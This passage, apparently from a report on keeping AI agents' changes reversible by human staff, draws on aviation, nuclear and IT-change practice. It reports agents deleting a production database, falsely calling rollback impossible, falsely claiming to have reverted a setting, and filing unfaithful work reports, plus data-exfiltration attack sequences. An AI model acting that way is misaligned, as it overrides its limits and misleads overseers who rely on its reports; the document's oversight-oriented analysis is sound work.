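The A320 controls pitch and roll with two types of computer, which have different processors and separately written software, so one design error is less likely to disable both. As faults accumulate, the system moves to simpler control modes. In the simplest electronic mode, the position of the pilot's stick directly sets the position of the control surfaces, without the usual automatic protections. Pilots still fly the aircraft in that mode, but they don't need the strength to move its surfaces by hand.

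These backups can be much better than manual reversion. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012), an account of a 2012 pilots' forum, quotes a Boeing pilot who said that the 787's autopilot stays engaged after both engines fail because a small turbine in the airflow powers it. An Airbus test pilot said that crews could switch off all eight of the A380's engine-driven hydraulic pumps and still fly normally, with the autopilot working. Both men were describing their own employers' products, but a 737 pilot pulling on cables after a double hydraulic failure still has a harder job than either crew.

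A serious argument against insisting on rollback that people can carry out is that an independent automatic backup might work better than tired people. If it does, a company that insists on using people may make itself less safe.

The strength of the argument depends on the evidence that the backup works, and the FAA requires a lot of it. An aircraft must survive any single control failure, however unlikely, except for physical jams, which have their own tests. It must also survive any combination of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be "extremely improbable", meaning less than once in a billion flight hours. An aircraft without manual reversion generally needs an emergency power source for its controls. If that source depends on airflow, the manufacturer should demonstrate in flight that it works.

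For fly-by-wire, the circular also calls for laboratory tests with realistic versions of all the connected systems. The manufacturer's test strategy should cover changes between control modes, with and without failures, and the worst combinations of faults.

No test programme could directly demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of such a rate, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one aircraft. They therefore rely largely on analysis, strict control of software development, and a design whose parts fail independently. The aircraft must also fly with the design that engineers assessed, and the circular says that only appropriate software should be loadable into the flight controls.

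One of the FAA's calculations applies directly to software. When a control jams, the chance that a further failure prevents a safe landing must be no more than 1 in 1,000. For each backup part, engineers multiply the failure rate by the longest time a fault could go unnoticed. Suppose routine changes silently break the booking company's restore script about once every 1,000 days. If engineers check the script daily, the chance of finding it broken in an emergency is at most about 1 in 1,000. If they check only every 90 days, the chance rises to about 9% just before a check.

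The booking company could supply good evidence for a simple automatic rollback. A mechanism that reinstalls the previous version of a service follows fixed steps, so engineers can read it and test it with faulty inputs. They can also run it on a spare copy after every change. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 successes in a row, which takes 25 days at 120 changes a day. The result would apply only to the kinds of change and failure that the trials included, but for those it might justify relying on the mechanism instead of the engineers.

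An AI agent is much harder to assess. Nobody has a complete specification of what it should do, so engineers cannot list the ways it might depart from one. Its provider may update the model, and the agent keeps altering the services around it, so earlier tests quickly become less reliable. A model from another company may not be independent in the way that the A320's computers are, because the two models may have learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. A second AI may still be useful as a backup, but nobody yet has the kind of evidence for it that persuaded regulators to accept aircraft without cables.

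### A standard for rollback staff

A company should design each rollback so that ordinary qualified staff can carry it out in the worst credible conditions. The two accidents and the certification rules both support this standard.

"Ordinary" should mean whoever is on shift. Suppose the booking company has twelve engineers on its rota, and only three of them can restore the main database. If the company picks three engineers at random for a shift, the chance that none of them can restore it is 84 in 220, or 38%. If nine of the twelve can, the chance falls to 1 in 220, or about 0.5%.

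The company also has to plan for its slowest engineer rather than the average. If the engineers take 40 minutes on average but the slowest needs 75, the rollback will miss a one-hour limit whenever she does it. The company can simplify the procedure until she finishes in time, or pair her with a faster colleague on every shift. It can also stop counting her as qualified for that type of change, provided the rota can be filled without her.

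Airline pilots hold licences and take regular checks, so "the average pilot" refers to a group with known minimum skills. The word "engineer" guarantees much less, so the company has to set its own minimum, such as having rolled back each type of change unaided within the time limit, and then make sure its engineers keep those skills.

The conditions of the rehearsal need equal care. They should resemble a credible bad night, which might begin at 3 a.m., several hours after the faulty change, with the agent switched off and two misleading alarms. A weekday morning rehearsal with a cause everybody already knows is more convenient but less realistic. The company does not have to plan for every disaster. The FAA excludes some cases in writing. For a landing with all engines failed, the manufacturer may assume a dry runway and no tailwind for the final stop. The booking company could likewise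 exclude the simultaneous loss of both its data centres, as long as the head of operations has approved the exclusion and the engineers know about it.

The company can still rely on specialists who are effectively on duty, such as a database expert paid to answer at any hour and start work within ten minutes. The rehearsal should then begin with the call to her. If she merely tends to pick up the phone, the company is relying on luck, the way the crew of United 232 was lucky that a training captain was on board.

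Some changes will fail this standard. If the best engineer needs 50 minutes to reverse a permissions change on a quiet afternoon, the least experienced shift probably can't reverse it within the one-hour limit at 3 a.m. The agent would then have to split the change into smaller batches, unless a tested script could restore the old values in time.

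## Checking that there is enough time and staff

Before the agent makes a change, the company can work out whether its staff could undo it soon enough. The rollback passes if

time required + margin ≤ time available

*Time available* is how long people have before serious harm, and *time required* is how long the whole rollback takes them. Both start at the first alert or complaint. The margin is extra time in case something goes wrong. The company should set the margin in advance, because otherwise someone who wants a change approved can call any leftover minutes a margin.

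Late alerts leave engineers less time for a rollback. If an agent sets wrong permissions that would do serious harm after five hours, and the first complaint comes after one hour, the engineers have four hours left. An earlier alert would help them even if the rollback itself got no faster.

### Restoring 600 permissions

An engineer needs about 4 minutes to restore one permission by hand. When people can share such work evenly, it takes them

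*n* × *m* ÷ *p*

minutes, where *n* is the number of items, *m* the minutes per item and *p* the number of people. Three engineers therefore need 600 × 4 ÷ 3 = 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours without a break. The rest of the rollback adds 65 minutes.

| Step | What happens | By hand (min) | With a script (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An engineer reads the alert and takes it seriously | 5 | 5 |
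| Diagnosing | The engineers trace the problem to the agent's change | 25 | 25 |
| Deciding | The person in charge orders the rollback | 5 | 5 |
| Gathering people and access | The engineers log in and find the saved values | 15 | 15 |
| Executing | They restore the 600 old values | 800 | 20 |
| Verifying | They check a sample of entries and make a test booking | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | | **865** | **85** |

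Suppose the engineers have 240 minutes. Working by hand, they would miss the deadline by more than ten hours. Calling in colleagues would not be enough, because meeting the deadline would take 14 people and the whole rota has 12. A fixed script that writes the saved values back in 20 minutes brings the total down to 85 minutes.

Even with the script, the rollback exceeds the company's one-hour limit, because the other steps alone take 65 minutes. The company could speed up diagnosis. It could also raise the limit to four hours for permissions of this kind, if it can show that serious harm takes that long to occur.

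Without a script, the agent would have to keep each batch to 131 permissions, the most that three engineers can restore in the 175 minutes left for typing. But small batches help only if the agent waits after each one for faults to appear. If it changed five batches of 120 within ten minutes, the engineers could have 600 wrong entries to restore.

### How nuclear regulators credit human action

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide when a nuclear plant may rely on people to act within a limited time. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged cables for both the main and the backup equipment that operators needed to shut down the reactor safely. The NRC then required plants to separate the main equipment from the backup, for instance with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. Some plants instead relied on operators to leave the control room and work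 valves or circuit breakers by hand, in some cases without NRC approval.

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), also called NUREG-1852, gives the agency's reviewers criteria for judging these actions when a plant asks for an exemption. A plant that meets the criteria may still need fire detectors and automatic sprinklers, for example, to comply with the fire rules.

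The guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. If a crew succeeds within the time available in one attempt out of three, the action is feasible but not necessarily reliable. It counts as reliable only if different crews have a high success rate in somewhat different conditions. Likewise, one successful rehearsal at the booking company would show only that a rollback is feasible.

The time test has the same form as the company's. The time needed for diagnosis and action, plus a margin, must fit between the first sign of fire and the moment when the plant can no longer reach a safe shutdown state. Analysts should generally use the shortest credible estimate of the time available. If a fire might disable a valve at any moment, they should assume it does so at the moment that leaves operators the least time to respond.

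To decide how large the margin should be, the NRC looked for data on operators' response times, found little that it could use directly, and in 2004 convened six experts. In one exercise, the experts estimated how long a cooling-water procedure with an assumed demonstration time of 24 minutes might take in a real fire. Their estimates ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. In a harder version, the fire had already closed three valves, and the experts thought a 32-minute procedure could take 43 to 60 minutes. They concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time.

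The doubling allows for problems that a demonstration may not include, such as a stiff valve wheel, water on the floor, a frightened operator or a mistake that needs correcting. The NRC presents it as an illustration, not a rule. It is based on six people's judgement about work in nuclear plants, so a software company should start with it and adjust it using its own records. For the booking company, doubling 85 minutes gives 170, which still fits within 240. Without the script, the same margin would limit the agent to 41 permissions at a time.

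Doubling a time estimate protects much less if the estimate is a guess. The experts heard of a complicated task that planners expected to take 30 minutes but took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. If the booking company's 85 minutes were wrong by the same factor, the rollback would take about 255 minutes and miss the deadline. All the times in the table are guesses until the company measures them with real staff.

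Operators need more than time. The NRC asks whether they can reach the equipment, whether it will still work, and whether instruments will show them that they need to act and, later, that the action succeeded. Plants generally get no credit for actions at equipment exposed to the fire. Keys, ladders, radios and protective clothing should be in working order and in fixed places that the operators know. At the booking company, the engineers would need working log-ins, a console and the saved list of old values, and would have to know where to find them.

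Plants should also have written procedures for these actions and should train every operator who might have to carry them out, so that no one has to find and study a rarely used procedure during a fire.

The staffing criterion is easy to overlook in an office. A plant must not count on someone for a manual action if that person is also fighting the same fire or running the control room. When the booking company's permissions fail, somebody will have to answer calls from managers and locked-out colleagues. If one of the three engineers does that, only two are left to restore permissions, so the company should either base its calculation on two engineers or give the calls to someone else.

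Finally, a crew has to demonstrate the action. The plant should pick an established crew at random, use the minimum staffing level, and start timing when the fire is detected. It should not lay out the tools beforehand or choose only from the crews that trained most recently. If the crew fails, the plant can assign more people, store equipment closer to where they need it, or replace the manual action with better fire protection. The booking company has similar choices, and it can also refuse to let the agent make the change.

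The amount of analysis depends on how tight the time is. For a simple action with several hours available, the NRC expects only a short justification. For a complicated one with tens of minutes at most, it accepts that its criteria may not settle the question. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation under the guide, runs to 98 pages and includes photographs of the equipment operators would handle. As with its rehearsals, the booking company would do the analysis once for each type of change.

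### Fatigue, absence and two faults at once

The 85-minute total is for three rested engineers dealing with one fault. The next table shows the totals in worse conditions, assuming that tired engineers take 50% longer on everything except the script and that the team deals with two faults one after the other.

| Conditions | By hand (min) | With the script (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Three rested engineers, one fault | 865 | 85 |
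| One engineer absent | 1,265 | 85 |
| Three tired engineers | 1,298 | 118 |
| Two similar faults | 1,730 | 170 |
| Three tired engineers and two similar faults | 2,595 | 235 |

Restoring the permissions by hand takes longer than an eight-hour shift, so the engineers would get tired and make more mistakes. If they mistyped 2% of the values, 12 of the 600 permissions would be wrong, and a check of 30 randomly chosen entries would miss all 12 more than half the time.

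With the script, an absence does no harm as long as the other two engineers can do every step. But if only the absent engineer's account can run the script, and finding a replacement takes 90 minutes, the total rises to 175 minutes. If the engineers are also tired and dealing with two faults, the total reaches 325 minutes and they miss the deadline.

Two faults alone take 170 minutes, which fits within 240 but no longer leaves room for the total to double. The engineers would save a little time by logging in only once, but they could lose far more if the symptoms overlapped and they had to work out which change had caused which symptom.

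Diagnosis is the least predictable step and, with the script, also the longest. If it took three hours, as it did in the Exchange Online outage, a single rollback would take 240 minutes, and the engineers would finish their checks just as time ran out. A clear record of what the agent had changed would then help much more than a faster script.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors Windows computers for attacks. The update supplied 21 input fields where the sensor expected 20, which crashed the computers. The incident shows what can happen when people have to repeat a simple repair many times, although it was caused by a vendor's routine update rather than an AI agent's change.

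CrowdStrike reacted fast. It released the update at 04:09 UTC and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The reversion protected any computer that came online afterwards, but it did not help computers that kept crashing before they could download the corrected file. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

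CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) listed the few steps needed for the repair on the day of the failure. Users were to restart the computer, preferably with a network cable attached, so that it might download the corrected file before crashing again. If it could not, somebody had to start it in safe mode or the Windows recovery environment, delete one file from one folder, shut the computer down and start it again.

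Disk encryption made this slower. Many companies encrypt their computers with BitLocker, a Windows feature, and staff might need a separate recovery key for each machine before they could reach the file. They also needed access to the stored keys while their other computers were down.

Virtual servers were easier to repair because administrators could work on them remotely. They could restore a snapshot from before 04:09, or attach the server's disk to a healthy server and delete the file from there.

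For physical machines, Microsoft (2024) released a tool that ran the repair from a USB drive. A person had to plug in the drive, restart the computer, open its boot menu, select the drive and, in many cases, type the recovery key. An alternative mode often avoided the key but required an account with administrator rights on that computer. Companies could also start machines over a wired network, although they first had to change the startup settings on some of them. CrowdStrike offered its own bootable images, which could take the recovery keys from a prepared list, according to its *Building Falcon Windows Host Recovery ISOs* (2024).

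Recovery took days. CrowdStrike began with manual repairs and introduced automated techniques on 22 July. By the evening of 24 July, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers still out of service on 24 July was probably higher than 3%.

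Each company had to find people to fix its own machines. If 20 technicians had to visit 5,000 crashed computers, and each visit took 15 minutes including the walk, they would need 62.5 hours, or nearly eight working days. A USB tool that cut each visit to 5 minutes would reduce this to about 21 hours, but the technicians would still have to make 5,000 visits. The booking company's script saves much more labour because one engineer can start it once, from one console, for all 600 permissions.

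An agent can create the same problem through many small changes. If the booking company stopped trusting its agent, it might want to undo all 120 of the previous day's changes. At ten minutes per change, three engineers would need 400 minutes for the execution alone, but only 240 are available. Each rollback might still be easy and pass the time test if an auditor checked it separately.

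## Sorting changes by whether people can undo them

The time test applies only to changes that somebody can undo. Extra staff cannot recall an email or bring back a deleted table that nobody copied. The booking company has to sort the agent's changes by what kind of recovery is possible, and who can carry it out, before it measures how long recovery takes.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi published a vocabulary for this in November 2026. They sort the actions an agent can take through a tool into five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest how freely the agent may act in each. The examples below are from the booking company.

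| Class | Meaning | Example | Agent's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Counting last month's cancellations | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the exact earlier state | Editing an internal settings file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Booking a room that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
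| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing access permissions | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing customer records to a stranger | Never act alone |

A change belongs in R1 only if it meets the three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded, someone has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may provide the record without meeting the other two conditions.

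A change with several effects takes the class of its worst one. An action the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4. So does deliberately sending content to an outsider, even if the sender can delete the message later. Changes to access rights fall in R3 by default, even if somebody saved the old values, partly because a person may read confidential files before anyone corrects the permissions.

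The classes apply only if the tool does what the agent asked. They would not have covered the Gemini CLI user's lost files, because that loss began with a failed command.

*Revisable by Design*, from April 2026, sorts actions into four classes: idempotent (used there to mean that the action leaves the outside world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible. A ticket that someone can cancel for a fee is compensable, and a settled payment is irreversible. The scheme has no equivalent of R3, so a database that one specialist could restore over a weekend would count as reversible. This omission matters little for the paper's purpose, which is to help an agent change course when its user revises a task, but a company needs the distinction to know what its night shift can undo.

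### Classing each change twice

Waghmare and Sufi assign each class relative to a principal, which is usually the agent. The engineers need a separate class because they have different tools. They may be able to open a backup that the agent can't reach, but they can't do anything that only the agent's account can do. Planning theory allows for this, since *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* defines uniform reversibility relative to a given set of available actions.

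| | Engineers can undo it | Engineers cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can undo it | The agent updates the program that writes the weekly sales report. Both can reinstall the saved version. | The agent relabels 9,000 old support tickets and keeps the earlier labels in storage that only its own account can open. |
| Agent cannot undo it | The agent deletes the staff training calendar. Last night's backup is in an account that only engineers can use. | The agent emails 300 itineraries to the wrong customers. |

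The deleted calendar is R3 for the agent because a person has to restore it, but R1 for the engineers, who can restore it in minutes. The relabelled tickets are R1 for the agent and R3 at best for the engineers, who would have to ask the storage provider for access. If the company used only the agent's class, it would require approval for deleting the calendar and let the agent relabel tickets freely.

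When the company classifies a change by whether its engineers can undo it, it should assume that the agent's accounts no longer work. It also has to add a deadline, because R1 does not include one. Without a deadline, restoring 600 values by hand counts as restoration even if it takes 13 hours.

### Trying the undo commands

Waghmare and Sufi tested several recovery methods on small files and databases they had made for the purpose. Restoring the whole file erased later work, while a three-way merge kept it. They also tried a more cautious rule, which restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. In all eight cases where a second writer had edited the file, this rule preserved the later work but left the agent's edit in place for a person to deal with.

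Each Git and database scenario was tested on two examples. Besides the lost merge markers, the Git tests exposed a failure that could do more damage in a busy team. When another contributor had committed work after the agent, the command to step back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, but an engineer in a hurry might not think to look for it.

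The database tests used SQLite, a small database program built into many applications. Deleting a table that the agent had created normally returned the database to its earlier state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, however, an empty internal table remained, so the researchers rate creating a table R2 rather than R1. If somebody had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table erased that row too. The database then matched its earlier state, so an engineer who checked only for that match would have missed the loss. The booking company's rule therefore separately requires a rollback to preserve later work.

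The most useful result was for updates to existing rows, which Waghmare and Sufi rate R4 because the tool makes each update final before it returns, leaving a later rollback command nothing to cancel. But when they saved the old values first, a conditional update restored them without affecting later edits to other rows, and it did nothing if somebody had since changed the same row. Saving the old values is often an easy way to move a change out of R4.

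Users of real agents have lost work in similar ways. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected public reports about 38 coding agents and other agent software. Only 1 of the 15 reports of a rollback described a full recovery. One user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. A user of another tool, Kilo Code, found that its revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents that agent had started. People mostly file such reports when something breaks, so 1 in 15 is not a success rate. The reports are still a good source of questions about an undo command, such as whose edits it covers.

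### How far to trust the ratings

Waghmare and Sufi also drafted ratings for 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The new rating matched the draft for 75 tools (51%), was higher for 67 and lower for 6. Agreement was worst for R1 (restorable), the class a company would most want to rely on. Of the 31 tools the draft had rated R1, Sufi kept one there and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4.

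The 51% doesn't measure accuracy, as the researchers say. Sufi is one of the two authors, and no independent person rated the tools. For 139 of the 148 tools, an AI proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. At least one proposal was wrong, because the AI put a browser search tool in R0 and overlooked its option to write a file. Other differences came from unclear boundaries, such as whether to count a notification that a change happens to trigger.

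The recovery tests are also limited, because the researchers chose the scenarios to probe particular claims and did not measure harm in any working company. The writers in the tests took turns, so none of them edited a file during a rollback.

Toolmakers' labels are no safer. Many tools carry hints for agents, for example that a tool only reads data or may destroy it. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes, the result differed from the draft for 118 of 481 tools. The hints also cannot express compensation. The booking company could sensibly borrow the five classes and the three conditions, but it should rate its own changes.

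A company that blocks every change outside R1 should also expect to lose useful work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks an agent's action unless the gate can find an adequate way to reverse it, using ratings that people wrote by hand. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the gate may have stopped some bad actions where the scores fell.

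### Taking the agent's word

The agent that made a change is an obvious source for its class, because it should be able to report what it did, but its classification needs checking. In the Replit incident, the agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not recover a database, and he then recovered it.

The database that the agent deleted in July 2025 held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, wrote on 19 July that Replit had called a rollback "impossible in this case" and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data*, 2025).

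Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Masad also said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The Stack quoted a description of the rollback feature that lists "any database changes" among the things it covers, which is further evidence against the agent's claim.

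Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent. The confusion persisted after the incident in at least one public record, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly machine-written entry that refers to "permanent data loss". A company that collects past incidents to help classify changes should therefore check how each one ended.

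In that case the agent was too pessimistic, and a user who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding data that a few clicks would have restored. The opposite error is at least as dangerous. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an agent that repeatedly claimed to have reverted an unauthorised setting when it had not.

False claims about finished work are common enough to plan for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents gave their users and found that 162 (37%) had at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. The reports covered coding work in general, so the share of false claims about reversibility could be higher or lower.

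An agent's attempt to recover can also go wrong. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents working in simulated shopping and other applications. In each case, the agent's code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent then did harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted for how the sample was drawn, the rate is about 25% (range 16% to 34%). In most of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated something it had already done, but in a few it emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the task. Three older or smaller models account for 123 of the 143 cases, so the newest agents may do better. The company should still test a rollback by the agent before writing R1 in the agent's column.

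An agent can draft the list of what it changed. An engineer or a fixed script should then confirm that the saved copy exists and opens.

### A sorting procedure

The booking company could sort each type of change as follows.

1. List every effect of the change, including messages it sends and programs that will act on the new data. The worst effect decides the class.
2. Find the saved earlier state and open it. If nobody can open it, assume that there is no copy.
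3. Class the change for the agent, then class it again for three engineers on duty with the agent's accounts disabled.
4. Put the engineers' rollback through the time test, including the margin.
5. Write down what later work could build up before anyone notices a fault, and how the engineers would keep it.
6. If any answer is missing, use R4 until an engineer has found it.

An engineer does this once for each type. A fixed script can then check each of the day's 120 changes against the size limit for its type and confirm that the copy exists. Here are five changes after sorting.

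| Change | Agent | Engineers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count last month's cancellations | R0 | R0 | Go ahead |
| Update the support-ticket service, which only staff use, with the old version saved | R1 | R1 | Go ahead |
| Rewrite 600 permissions, with the old values saved and a tested script | R3 | R3 | An engineer approves it first |
| Cancel 30 hotel reservations | R2 | R3 | The head of operations must grant an exception |
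| Merge duplicate customer records and delete the originals | R4 | R4 | Block until the agent saves a copy |

The ticket service passes the time test. Reinstalling the old version takes 10 minutes and the other steps take 65. Doubling the total for the margin gives 150 minutes, well within the eight-hour limit.

The permissions also pass, provided the company has raised their limit to four hours. They stay in R3 because, although the script can restore the old values, anyone who has already read a file may still remember what was in it.

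The reservations have different classes for the agent and the engineers because their spending limits differ. Suppose the agent may spend up to $10,000 on replacement rooms, while nobody on the night shift may spend anything. The agent can then compensate the customers by itself, but the engineers would have to wake a manager. If the company gave the shift the same budget, the reservations would be R2 for the engineers too.

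Saving copies of the original customer records would move the merge to R1, but only for a while. Once customers make bookings under the merged records, engineers undoing the merge also have to reattach those bookings. If the company deletes the copies after seven days, the merge returns to R4 on the eighth. The change record should therefore give the date the class expires.

Whether to redesign or abandon a change that fails the sort is a separate decision.

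### Changes that people can undo only one at a time

Even if all 120 changes in a day were R1 for the engineers, they might not be able to undo the whole day's work. They would have to find the 400 minutes and undo the changes in the right order.

Suppose the agent adds a new format for customer addresses on Monday, switches the invoice service to that format on Tuesday and deletes the old format on Wednesday, saving a copy. Each change has a simple undo. But if the engineers undo Monday's change on Thursday, the invoice service stops working because it now depends on the new format. They have to restore the old format first, then the old invoice service, and only then remove the new format. Undoing one step can depend on another step that nobody has undone yet (tianpan.co, 2026). An engineer can work out the order on paper for three changes, but for 120 she needs a record of which change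 depends on which.

Small risks of failure also add up. If each rollback works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all 120 work is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%.

Actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Reading a customer's file and fetching a web page are both R0, but an agent that reads the file and then puts the customer's details into the web address it requests has disclosed them, which is R4. Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a guard for such sequences. Once the agent has read data, the guard rates any action that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of earlier tests, Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule that paused only actions rated as writing would have paused 18. The guard would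 have caught the other 11 because it treats a request for a web page as a possible leak. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, make the same point about groups of agents, which can together produce an effect that a supervisor has forbidden even though each agent passes its own permission check.

Rating a sequence by its worst step misses this build-up. Kang and colleagues score sequences that way, so a sequence of a hundred steps that each score 0.9 also scores 0.9.

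The company can correct for this by sorting the accumulated changes as well as the latest one. Before each change, a script would check whether the engineers on shift could still undo everything since the last baseline. Because the time estimate is doubled, it can be at most 120 of the 240 minutes available. Diagnosis and the other fixed steps take 65 of those 120 minutes, leaving 55. At ten minutes per change, three engineers could undo 16 changes in that time. The agent makes that many in a little over three hours, after which it would have to wait for a new baseline.

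Restoring everything to a baseline in one operation may be much faster than undoing changes one by one. *Revisable by Design* assumes that compensation never gets easier as an agent rolls back further, but for people it can. Restoring Sunday night's copy of all 40 services might take an hour, while finding and undoing Tuesday afternoon's changes might take a day. After the full restore, the engineers would have to put back two days of reservations, and the company should count that work as part of the restore time.

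## Writing the rollback plan before the change is made

Even when there is a saved copy and enough time to restore it, somebody has to know which commands to run and in what order. A *rollback plan* records these steps for one change, along with the conditions for using the plan and the people and tools it needs. IT departments have long written such plans, which they call *back-out plans*. The departments usually assume that someone who understands the change wrote the plan or can be reached by phone. That may not be true when an AI agent makes the change, so the plan has to be usable by someone unfamiliar with it.

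### How IT departments plan for failed changes

Change management is the process of deciding which changes to make to an organisation's IT systems and how to make them. ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, calls it "change enablement". AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, which cites the official practice guide, defines the purpose of change enablement as maximising the number of successful changes by assessing risks, authorising changes and managing the schedule.

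Under Maine State Government's *Change Management Policy*, the person who wants a change requests it, starts an impact analysis and names the people it will affect. An advisory board reviews the risks and checks for scheduling conflicts, one of its co-chairs authorises the change, and an implementer then follows the approved plan. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's account of ITIL practice, describes a faster approval for emergencies, with the documentation and a full review afterwards.

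Sources differ on when to write the rollback plan. *IT Governance and Service Management*, by the training provider Bakkah, has the team write it after the board approves the change. The consultancy Advisera says ITIL recommends including a procedure for failed changes in the assessment. For an agent's changes, the plan should come before approval. Otherwise nobody can reject a change for having a poor rollback plan, and an agent that acts seconds after approval may finish before anyone writes a plan.

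The plan also needs a trigger, a condition agreed in advance for rolling back. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* (2023) describes a team without one. After a routine change, part of the team's network becomes unreachable, and it stays unreachable while they decide whether to roll back everything or repair that part. The booking company could avoid this delay by writing, for example, "roll back if more than 1 in 200 bookings fails over ten minutes".

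Somebody must have the authority to act on the trigger. PeopleCert's *ITIL 4 Plan, Implement and Control* (2025), a sample exam paper from ITIL's owner, quotes guidance that authority should sit as close to the work as possible, because referring decisions upwards slows things down and gives a false sense of security. An engineer on duty should therefore be able to order a rollback without asking the head of operations. If the same principle were applied to approving changes, the agent would approve its own, since it is closest to the work. A sensible adaptation is to give approval authority to the engineers who would have to undo the change.

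After a rollback, the team reviews what happened. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests recording the exact versions involved, how much traffic the new one handled, the alerts, the reason for the rollback and any compensating actions. The booking company would also want to know which step of the plan confused people, so it can correct the plan before the agent makes another change of that type.

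### What the US federal controls require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards institute's catalogue of safeguards, requires an organisation to review each proposed configuration change, approve or reject it, document the decision, keep records and monitor the work. A separate control requires the organisation to retain previous versions of its baseline configuration "to support rollback", including software, configuration files and associated documentation. NIST uses "baseline" for a reviewed and agreed specification, so a configuration can qualify as one even if nobody has shown that they can restore it.

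Among NIST's controls on baselines, change control, impact analysis and access, only the one on keeping old versions mentions rollback. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, from the programme that assesses cloud services for the US government, applies that control to systems in Classes C and D but not to those in Class B. NIST also requires a contingency plan with recovery objectives, restoration priorities and roles, but for the whole system, not for each change. An organisation could apparently meet all these controls by storing old versions, without written steps for undoing a given change.

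That omission matters less when staff know the system well, which the controls assume they do. NIST expects the people who analyse a change's impact to have the necessary skills and technical expertise. When two people must authorise a change, both should be able to tell whether it correctly implements what the organisation approved. Many software companies go further and have the team that builds a service also support it, which AWS summarises as "you build it, you run it".

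### What is lost when an AI writes the change

A person who writes a thin rollback plan can supply details it leaves out. If the plan says only "restore the previous version and check", she may remember that she also changed a setting, or that a report in the finance department uses the same table. When a command fails, her colleagues can phone her.

The agent may be unavailable or distrusted when the change has to be rolled back. Even if it is running, it may no longer have the session in which it made the change, and would have to reconstruct its reasons from whatever records exist. Approvers also learn less from questioning an agent than from questioning a human author. A vague answer from her shows that she has not thought about the rollback, but an agent may answer fluently whether or not it has.

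ITIL's guidance may soon cover more of this. According to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, updates planned for the second half of 2026 will add established uses of AI to selected practice guides.

### What a stranger needs

A rollback plan for an agent's change should contain what the author would have said on the phone:

1. The starting state, which is how the system should look before the rollback begins, and the baseline to return to.
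2. Numbered commands, written out in full with the real names of servers, files and tables.
3. The expected result of each command.
4. Stop conditions, meaning results after which the engineer should go no further, and whom she should call.
5. The point of no return, as a clock time or an event that she can recognise.
6. The later work that the rollback could erase, and how to keep it.
7. A final check that the service works for customers.

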